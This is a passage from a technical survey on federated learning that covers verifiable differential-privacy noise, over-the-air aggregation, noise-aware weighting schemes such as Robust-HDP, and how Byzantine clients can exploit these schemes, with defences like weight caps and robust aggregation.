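A more precise method requires the client to prove separately that it clipped its gradient and that it drew its noise from the agreed distribution. In the example with 10 million parameters, a clipping threshold of 1 would then limit the attackers' uphill push to 0.3, just below the honest clients' 0.35.

No statistical test of a client's noise can replace a proof. Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, cite their own 2026 finding that a backdoor in a differential privacy library can weaken its protection by any amount while its output remains computationally indistinguishable from an honest library's.

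A client can prove that its noise is random only if it cannot choose that noise. One way to ensure this is a joint coin toss, in which the client commits to a secret bit and the server then announces a random bit of its own. The noise bit is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The result is fair as long as one party chose at random, and only the client knows the result. The sum of many such bits follows a binomial distribution, which is close to normal. The client can prove that it calculated the sum correctly and added it to the clipped gradient. This would stop attacks such as RING, whose clients need to choose noise that cancels out.

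Such proofs take a lot of computation. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains that common privacy mechanisms are hard to express in the arithmetic that proof systems use. According to Sun and He, an earlier system based on binomial noise takes more than 30 minutes to protect a single number at ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, protecting 100,000 of them would take almost six years.

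Sun and He replace binomial noise with discrete Laplace noise, which takes each integer value r with probability proportional to e^(−|r|/t), where t is the largest change that one record can cause, divided by ε. Whole numbers suit the proof system and avoid privacy leaks from rounding. Generating a proof is between 50 and about 4,000,000 times as fast as with binomial noise, and the speedup grows as the privacy guarantee becomes stronger.

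The method does not yet solve the problem in federated training, where clients add the noise. In Sun and He's design, servers add it and prove that they have done so correctly. The design's privacy guarantee also measures changes by the sum of absolute differences over all coordinates. For a vector of Euclidean norm 1 with 100,000 coordinates, this sum can reach 316, so applying the method directly would require far more noise than the Gaussian mechanism. A privacy analysis that allowed a small δ could reduce the difference. Sun and He also mention a 2024 system that proves private training steps with Gaussian noise, but it does not account for the privacy lost through floating-point rounding.

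More recent work still describes overhead as the main obstacle. *PAC to the Future* (2026) identifies it as the difficulty in proofs for PAC privacy, a framework that automatically determines how little noise a computation needs. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* notes that practical federated systems keep their proofs to simple statements. Even a perfect proof of clipping and noise does not cover the training data, so a client with deliberately mislabeled examples can follow every step correctly and still send a harmful gradient.

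### Updates that add up in the air

Phones can also combine their updates by radio. All clients transmit at once on the same frequency, each with an amplitude proportional to its gradient. The waves add together, so the server receives their sum, along with noise from its own receiver. Here, the signal-to-noise ratio has its engineering meaning of received signal power divided by noise power. The server cannot apply Krum or a median because it never receives individual updates.

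Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEV-SGD*, study how the clients' transmission power affects the damage an attacker can do. The usual method, channel inversion, makes all honest signals arrive equally strong by having clients with poorer connections transmit at higher power. The weakest connection therefore limits how strongly every honest signal arrives. An attacker can ignore this and transmit at full power. Fan and colleagues prove that an attacker does the most damage by sending the reversed gradient as strongly as possible.

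Their alternative, best effort voting (BEV), has every honest client transmit at full power regardless of its connection. Clients with good connections then count for more in the sum, but attackers no longer drown out the rest. If all clients have the same power limit and similar connections that vary randomly between rounds, the theory guarantees convergence with a small enough step size for f attackers among n clients if

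f < n / (1 + √(πn)/2) with channel inversion, and f < n/2 with BEV.

The paper prints the first limit without dividing √(πn) by 2, but the version above follows from the paper's own convergence condition. With channel inversion, training tolerates at most 2 attackers among 10 clients, 10 among 100 and 34 among 1,000, so the tolerable share shrinks as the federation grows. With BEV, the limits are 4, 49 and 499.

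Fan and colleagues also bound the speed of training. Over K rounds, the average of E‖g‖² is at most

(1/√K) · [2LΩ(F(w₀) − F_min)/(cω²) + c(V_in + R/Ω)].

Here ω is the average strength of the honest signals minus that of the attackers, Ω grows with the total received power, R measures receiver noise, and c depends on the step size. Both methods therefore converge at a rate of 1/√K if ω is positive, but with different constants. If receiver noise is negligible and the server chooses the best c, the number of rounds needed is proportional to Ω/ω². For 10 similar clients, the formulas give these values, relative to channel inversion without an attack:

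| Attackers | Channel inversion | BEV |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 63 | 4.2 |
| 3 | no guarantee | 10 |
| 4 | no guarantee | 45 |

Simulations with 10 clients and a small network for MNIST digits gave similar results. Without an attack, BEV was about 2% less accurate than channel inversion. When the client with the strongest connection attacked, channel inversion failed but BEV still learned. With four attackers, channel inversion failed and BEV converged slowly. Channel inversion did somewhat better than the theory suggests, converging whenever there were fewer than four attackers.

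Fan and colleagues did not test random noise, but their model implies that it would do much less harm than a reversed gradient. If one of 10 clients transmits noise at full power and the honest gradients agree, the ratio of signal power to attack noise is about 8 with channel inversion and 64 with BEV. The transmitter's power limit restricts the attacker's noise much as clipping does, but the server cannot enforce that limit. With either method, a single attacker with a much stronger transmitter, or one much closer to the server, can overpower all the honest clients.

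## Weighting updates by their noise, 2021 to 2026

If clients choose their own privacy levels, one honest update can be thousands of times noisier than another. With noise-aware averaging, the server gives noisier updates less weight. This reduces the influence of both a hospital that adds heavy noise for privacy and an attacker who sends large random noise. The method is weak against an attacker who sends a false update with hardly any noise.

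### The best weights

Suppose that the updates of n clients all have the true update as their mean, and that their errors are independent. Let vᵢ be the total variance of client i's update. If the server averages the updates with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the result has the right mean and a variance of

w₁²v₁ + … + wₙ²vₙ.

Moving a little weight from client j to client i changes this sum in proportion to wᵢvᵢ − wⱼvⱼ. At the minimum no such move helps, so wᵢvᵢ must be the same for all clients. The best weights are therefore proportional to 1/vᵢ:

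wᵢ = (1/vᵢ) / (1/v₁ + … + 1/vₙ).

The variance of the average is then 1/(1/v₁ + … + 1/vₙ). For nine clients with variance 1 and a tenth that is noisier, the server gets these results:

| Variance of the tenth update | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights | Tenth update left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.108 | 0.111 |

At a variance of 100, the tenth client gets 0.1% of the weight, and the server could ignore it with little effect. At a variance of 4, it gets 2.7% and improves the average slightly. The benefit is larger when most clients are noisy. With one client at variance 1 and nine at 4, using only the least noisy update leaves a variance of 1, while weighting all ten reduces it to 0.31.

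Weighting a noisy message works better than excluding it only if the message still contains a true update. Suppose the true update has norm 1 and the tenth client's noise has a variance of 4. Excluding that client gives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 9. Weighting its message raises the SNR to 9.25 if the noise is added to a true update, but lowers it to 8.76 if the client sends only noise. If the variance is 100, weighting a message of pure noise lowers the SNR only to 8.99. A server that cannot distinguish the two cases therefore loses little by weighting.

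### Weights from declared privacy levels

To use these weights, the server needs a measure of how noisy each update is. *Projected Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2022) relies on the ε that each client declares. Its simpler method, WeiAvg, weights each client in proportion to its ε.

The standard deviation of privacy noise is proportional to 1/ε, so its variance is proportional to 1/ε². For clients that are otherwise alike, the best weights are therefore proportional to ε², not ε. In one of Liu and colleagues' test settings, about two of 20 clients have an ε near 10 and the rest have an ε near 0.1. If the noise variance is 1 for the first two, it is 10,000 for the others. The variance of the average is 450 with equal weights, 4.2 with WeiAvg and 0.5 with inverse-variance weights.

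Both methods achieve low variance by ignoring most of the data. The two clients with weak privacy get 92% of the weight under WeiAvg and 99.9% under inverse-variance weighting. Liu and colleagues warn that such clients may dominate the others and bias the model.

Their second method, PFA, tries to extract more from the noisy updates:

1. The server divides clients into a "public" group with large ε and a "private" group with small ε.
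2. It averages the public updates, weighted by ε, and finds the main directions of that average.
3. It averages the private updates in the same way and keeps only the part that lies along those directions.
4. It combines the two averages in proportion to each group's total ε.

In a model with 100,000 parameters, keeping one direction removes all but a 100,000th of the private clients' noise variance. One direction was also enough for the best accuracy in the experiments, as expected, because the printed algorithm takes its directions from a single average vector, which has only one. Private clients can then change the length of the server's step but not its direction, which the public clients alone determine.

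When a tenth of the clients had an ε near 10 and the rest had an ε near 0.1, a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits with plain averaging did no better than guessing. PFA still reached a useful accuracy. When ε varied less, plain averaging, WeiAvg and PFA performed about equally well. A variant, PFA+, has private clients send only the part of their update that lies along the previous round's directions. In a test with 50 clients, this cut total uploads from 377 MB to 40 MB.

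Both methods assume that clients report ε truthfully. If the other clients' values add up to 21, a client that claims an ε of 21 gets half the total weight under WeiAvg. A client may lie to sabotage the model, gain influence over it, or collect a larger payment from a server that pays for less noisy data. Truthful reporting doesn't prevent attacks either, because WeiAvg fixes its weights before the updates arrive. Blanchard and colleagues' lemma therefore applies, and a single client can still force any result it likes.

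*FIVA* (2025), a method for training on CT scans, multiplies inverse-variance weights by each client's share of the data. Clients send the variances with their updates, so the server again depends on their honesty.

### Estimating noise from the updates

The server can avoid this dependence by measuring the noise itself. *Probabilistic Inference for Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2021) estimates a party's variance from its squared distance to the consensus, an average of all parties weighted by the inverse of their variances.

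Malekmohammadi, Yu and Cao (2024), in *Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning*, proposed a more elaborate method called Robust-HDP. It builds on an observation that PFA also uses: during training, gradients stay close to a small number of directions. Privacy noise spreads over all of them. In each round, Robust-HDP works as follows:

1. Each client trains with clipped gradients, adds the noise its own privacy level requires, and sends its update.
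2. The server places the n updates side by side as the columns of a matrix M, with one row per parameter.
3. It splits M into a low-rank matrix L, whose columns combine a few shared directions, and a remainder S, which should be sparse.
4. It takes the squared norm of column i of S as its estimate of vᵢ.
5. It weights each update by the inverse of that estimate and adds the weighted average to the model.

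The server uses robust principal component analysis for the split. It looks for the L and S that add up to M and minimize

(sum of the singular values of L) + λ · (sum of the absolute entries of S).

A calculation shows why this separates noise from signal. If λ has its usual value of 1/√d and 20 updates share a gradient of norm 1 with normally distributed entries, the penalty for that gradient is √20, or about 4.5, in L and 16 in S. For an independent noise vector of norm R, the penalty is R in L and 0.8R in S. The shared gradient therefore ends up in L and most of the noise in S.

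The theorem behind this technique assumes that S consists mostly of zeros, but Gaussian noise makes every entry nonzero. Malekmohammadi and colleagues argue that S is approximately sparse because a few clients usually account for most of the noise. In a simulated federation of 20 clients, six had much noisier updates than the other 14. If all clients are about equally noisy, the argument fails, but there is also little reason to use unequal weights.

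The estimates only need to be right relative to one another, since a common factor cancels from the weights. The server can also make them from part of the update. For a network with 11 million parameters, using 200,000 of them gave weights close to the best ones.

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* warns that discarding or reweighting updates changes the sensitivity calculation behind a privacy guarantee. This matters if the server adds the noise after weighting, because one record could then change the weights as well as the update. In Robust-HDP, clients add noise before sending their updates, so no later processing can weaken the guarantee for those updates. But the server must see each update separately, so it cannot use secure aggregation to reduce the noise each client has to add.

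### Why batch size matters

A client's ε does not by itself determine how noisy its update is. Suppose a client has N examples and goes through them K times per round in batches of b, at learning rate η. It takes KN/b steps. Each step's gradient carries noise with a total variance of dC²z²/b², where C is the clipping threshold and z is the noise scale that the privacy budget requires. The noise variance of the whole update is therefore

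vᵢ = K · (N/b) · η² · dC²z²/b².

A small batch makes each step noisier and increases the number of steps. Malekmohammadi and colleagues emphasize the resulting factor of 1/b³, but z also depends on b, because a larger batch is more likely to include any given record. In their privacy theorem, z grows as √(b/N)/ε for a fixed number of passes through the data. Substituting this cancels N and makes vᵢ proportional to 1/(b²ε²). A batch of 16 then produces 64 times the variance of a batch of 128, instead of 512 times.

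More steps also produce more signal. The client with batches of 16 takes eight times as many steps as the one with batches of 128. If the gradient changes little during the round, the useful part of the first client's update is eight times as long, so both updates have the same SNR. Inverse-variance weights do not take this into account, because their derivation assumes that all updates have the same mean.

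The difference can cancel the benefit of inverse-variance weighting. Suppose 20 clients have the same ε, and five use each of the batch sizes 16, 32, 64 and 128. Compared with equal weights, inverse-variance weights reduce the variance of the average by a factor of seven, but they also shrink the signal, so the SNR stays exactly the same. Weights proportional to batch size would raise the SNR by half.

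### Experiments with Robust-HDP

Malekmohammadi and colleagues trained image classifiers for 200 rounds on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The main tests used 20 clients with similar data. Their batch sizes ranged from 16 to 128, and their ε came from one of nine distributions. The next table gives the noise variance per parameter in the first averaged update on Fashion-MNIST. The oracle computes the best weights from the true variances.

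| Clients' ε | Weights by dataset size | WeiAvg | Robust-HDP | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normally distributed around 2 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| spread evenly from 0.2 to 5 | 16.28 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| near 0.2 or near 0.5 | 85.70 | 48.15 | 13.86 | 13.81 |

Robust-HDP thus estimated the noise almost perfectly, but its advantage in accuracy was less consistent. It was the most accurate method in 27 of the 36 combinations of dataset and ε distribution. In the first setting in the table, its average had about a quarter of WeiAvg's noise, but its model reached only 75.1% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for WeiAvg. On the harder tasks, none of the private methods came close to the accuracy of training without privacy. On CIFAR-10, the best private method reached 33%, compared with 74% without privacy.

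Further tests on CIFAR-10 varied fewer things at a time. They show when noise-aware weights improve on weighting by dataset size:

| What differed between clients | Change in accuracy with Robust-HDP |
|---|---|
| ε and dataset size | −0.5 to +15.0 points |
| batch size and dataset size | +0.1 to +2.0 points |
| dataset size only | −2.9 to +0.3 points |

Robust-HDP helped most when ε varied and only slightly when batch sizes varied. This fits the calculation above, in which batch size changes the noise and the signal together.

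The paper's convergence theorem does not explain these gains. Its error bound sums all clients' noise variances without weighting them, so giving a noisy client less weight does not lower that part of the bound.

To test false reports, Malekmohammadi and colleagues had one client with an ε of 0.95 declare other values. This harmed WeiAvg and PFA but had no effect on Robust-HDP, because Robust-HDP never uses the declared ε.

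Robust-HDP did less well when clients held different kinds of data. In a test on MNIST, each of 60 clients held images of at most eight of the ten digits. Robust-HDP was the most accurate method for five of the nine ε distributions when all clients used batches of 128, but for only four when batch sizes varied. With varied batch sizes, it was also the least accurate for one distribution, at 61.8% compared with 68.1% for PFA.

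The estimated weights were still close to those that minimize noise, but minimizing noise was no longer the right goal, because six of the 60 clients held more than half the weight and the model depended mainly on their data. Malekmohammadi and colleagues suggest that clients with little memory compute a large batch in several parts, so that all clients can use the same batch size, although the server then has to wait longer for the clients that do this.

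### The quiet attacker

Apart from the false reports of ε, these tests included no attacks, but the formula for the weights implies that high-variance noise would have almost no effect. Suppose 6 of 20 clients send noise with σ = 200 in a model with 100,000 parameters, and the honest updates have a variance of 1. If the server estimates the variances correctly, the attackers' noise in the average has a norm of about 0.000003. With norm clipping, the same attack left noise of norm 0.12.

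The same formula benefits an attacker who sends low-noise updates. If nine honest updates have a variance of 1 and the tenth has a variance of 0.01, the tenth client receives 100/109, or about 92%, of the weight. This weighting is the best choice if the tenth update is honest. But if that client sends the reversed gradient −g with equally little noise, the weighted average is about −0.83g, and the server moves the model toward higher loss. With equal weights, the average would have been 0.8g, and the attack would have done little harm.

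Robust-HDP would probably not detect the reversal, because it measures how far an update lies from the shared directions, and changing g to −g leaves that distance the same. The attacker can train normally, skip the privacy noise and reverse the sign without knowing anything about the other clients.

An attacker can capture most of the weight more easily when honest clients use strong privacy. In the earlier federation of 20 clients with 100,000 parameters, honest privacy noise has a norm of about 3.2 and batches of 2,100 leave a sampling error of about 0.02, so a single client that skips the noise gets 99.9% of the weight. In a federation of ten where the other nine are equally noisy, an attacker holds more than half the weight if its variance is below a ninth of each other client's.

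Estimating variance from the distance to the consensus can amplify the problem. A client with a large weight pulls the consensus toward itself, which shortens its measured distance and raises its weight further. Suppose the tenth client's variance is 0.01, and the server starts with equal weights and alternates between estimating variances and updating the consensus. The tenth client's weight rises to 50%, then 77%, then 94%, and approaches 100%.

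*WinFLoRA* (2026) avoids this feedback by comparing each client's update with the main directions of the others' updates. The method is for LoRA, a technique that fine-tunes large models by training small added matrices. It weights each client in proportion to 1/(σ̂ᵢ + τ), where σ̂ᵢ is the client's estimated noise scale. If that scale is a standard deviation, the quiet client in the example gets 53% of the weight instead of 92%.

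*WinFLoRA* also uses the extra weight to reward clients for adding less noise. This incentive works for honest clients who care more about the model than about privacy, but an attacker who adds little noise gets the same reward. The constant τ is only 10⁻⁸, enough to prevent division by zero. Raising τ to 0.5 in the same example would reduce the low-noise client's share to 22%.

### Caps and robust rules

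The simplest remedy is to cap every client's weight. With one loud client among ten, a 20% cap changes nothing, because the other nine receive only about 11% each. With the quiet attacker, the cap keeps the average at 0.6g. But when the quiet client is honest, the cap raises the variance of the average from 0.009 to 0.072, which is not much better than the 0.090 from equal weights.

Alternatively, the server can raise every variance below the median to the median. At least half the clients then share the highest weight, so no client can hold more than 2/n of the total. The nine ordinary clients and the quiet one would each get 10%. The server still gives less weight to clients noisier than the median, which protects it from loud noise.

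Robust aggregation rules do not all solve the problem. If privacy noise dominates the honest updates and one of ten clients sends −g without noise, the methods give these results on average:

| Method | Server's step |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.80g |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.75g |
| Inverse-variance weights, capped at 20% | 0.60g |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.51g |
| Inverse-variance weights | −0.83g |
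| Krum | −g |

Krum fails for the same reason as inverse-variance weighting. Whenever the true gradient is less than half as long as the honest noise, a message without noise is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum picks it. The median also favors values near the center, but it limits their influence enough that the step still points downhill.

A cap on weights does not limit the length of an update, so the server also needs to clip updates. If the attacker sent −10g, a weight of 20% would be enough to reverse the step. A check on direction, such as Xiang and colleagues' comparison with a gradient from the server's own data, would detect the reversal.

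Recent methods include some of these safeguards. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) caps each client's weight and bounds the norm of its update. The server alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the model to minimize a common objective, rather than deriving the weights from noise. The paper proves that training under attack converges to a neighborhood of the optimum, and it tests the method against five attacks on two datasets.

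*An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) starts with weights based on each client's validation performance and the stability of its updates. It then adjusts the weights according to the updates' directions, keeping them within a region around their starting values. This limits sudden shifts of weight to one client, and using direction could help against a reversed gradient. But validation is local, so if clients report their own results, an attacker can misreport them just as it can misreport ε.

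Other work relies on a robust aggregation rule alone. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* combines clipping and Gaussian noise with a trimmed mean, which would limit a quiet attacker's influence. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* uses the standard worst-case guarantee for such rules.

That guarantee weakens when honest clients differ in noise, because it allows an error proportional to the average spread of their updates. Suppose 14 of 20 clients are honest, 13 of them with a variance of 1 and one very private client with a variance of 100. The allowed squared error is then about eight times as large as it would be if all 14 had a variance of 1.
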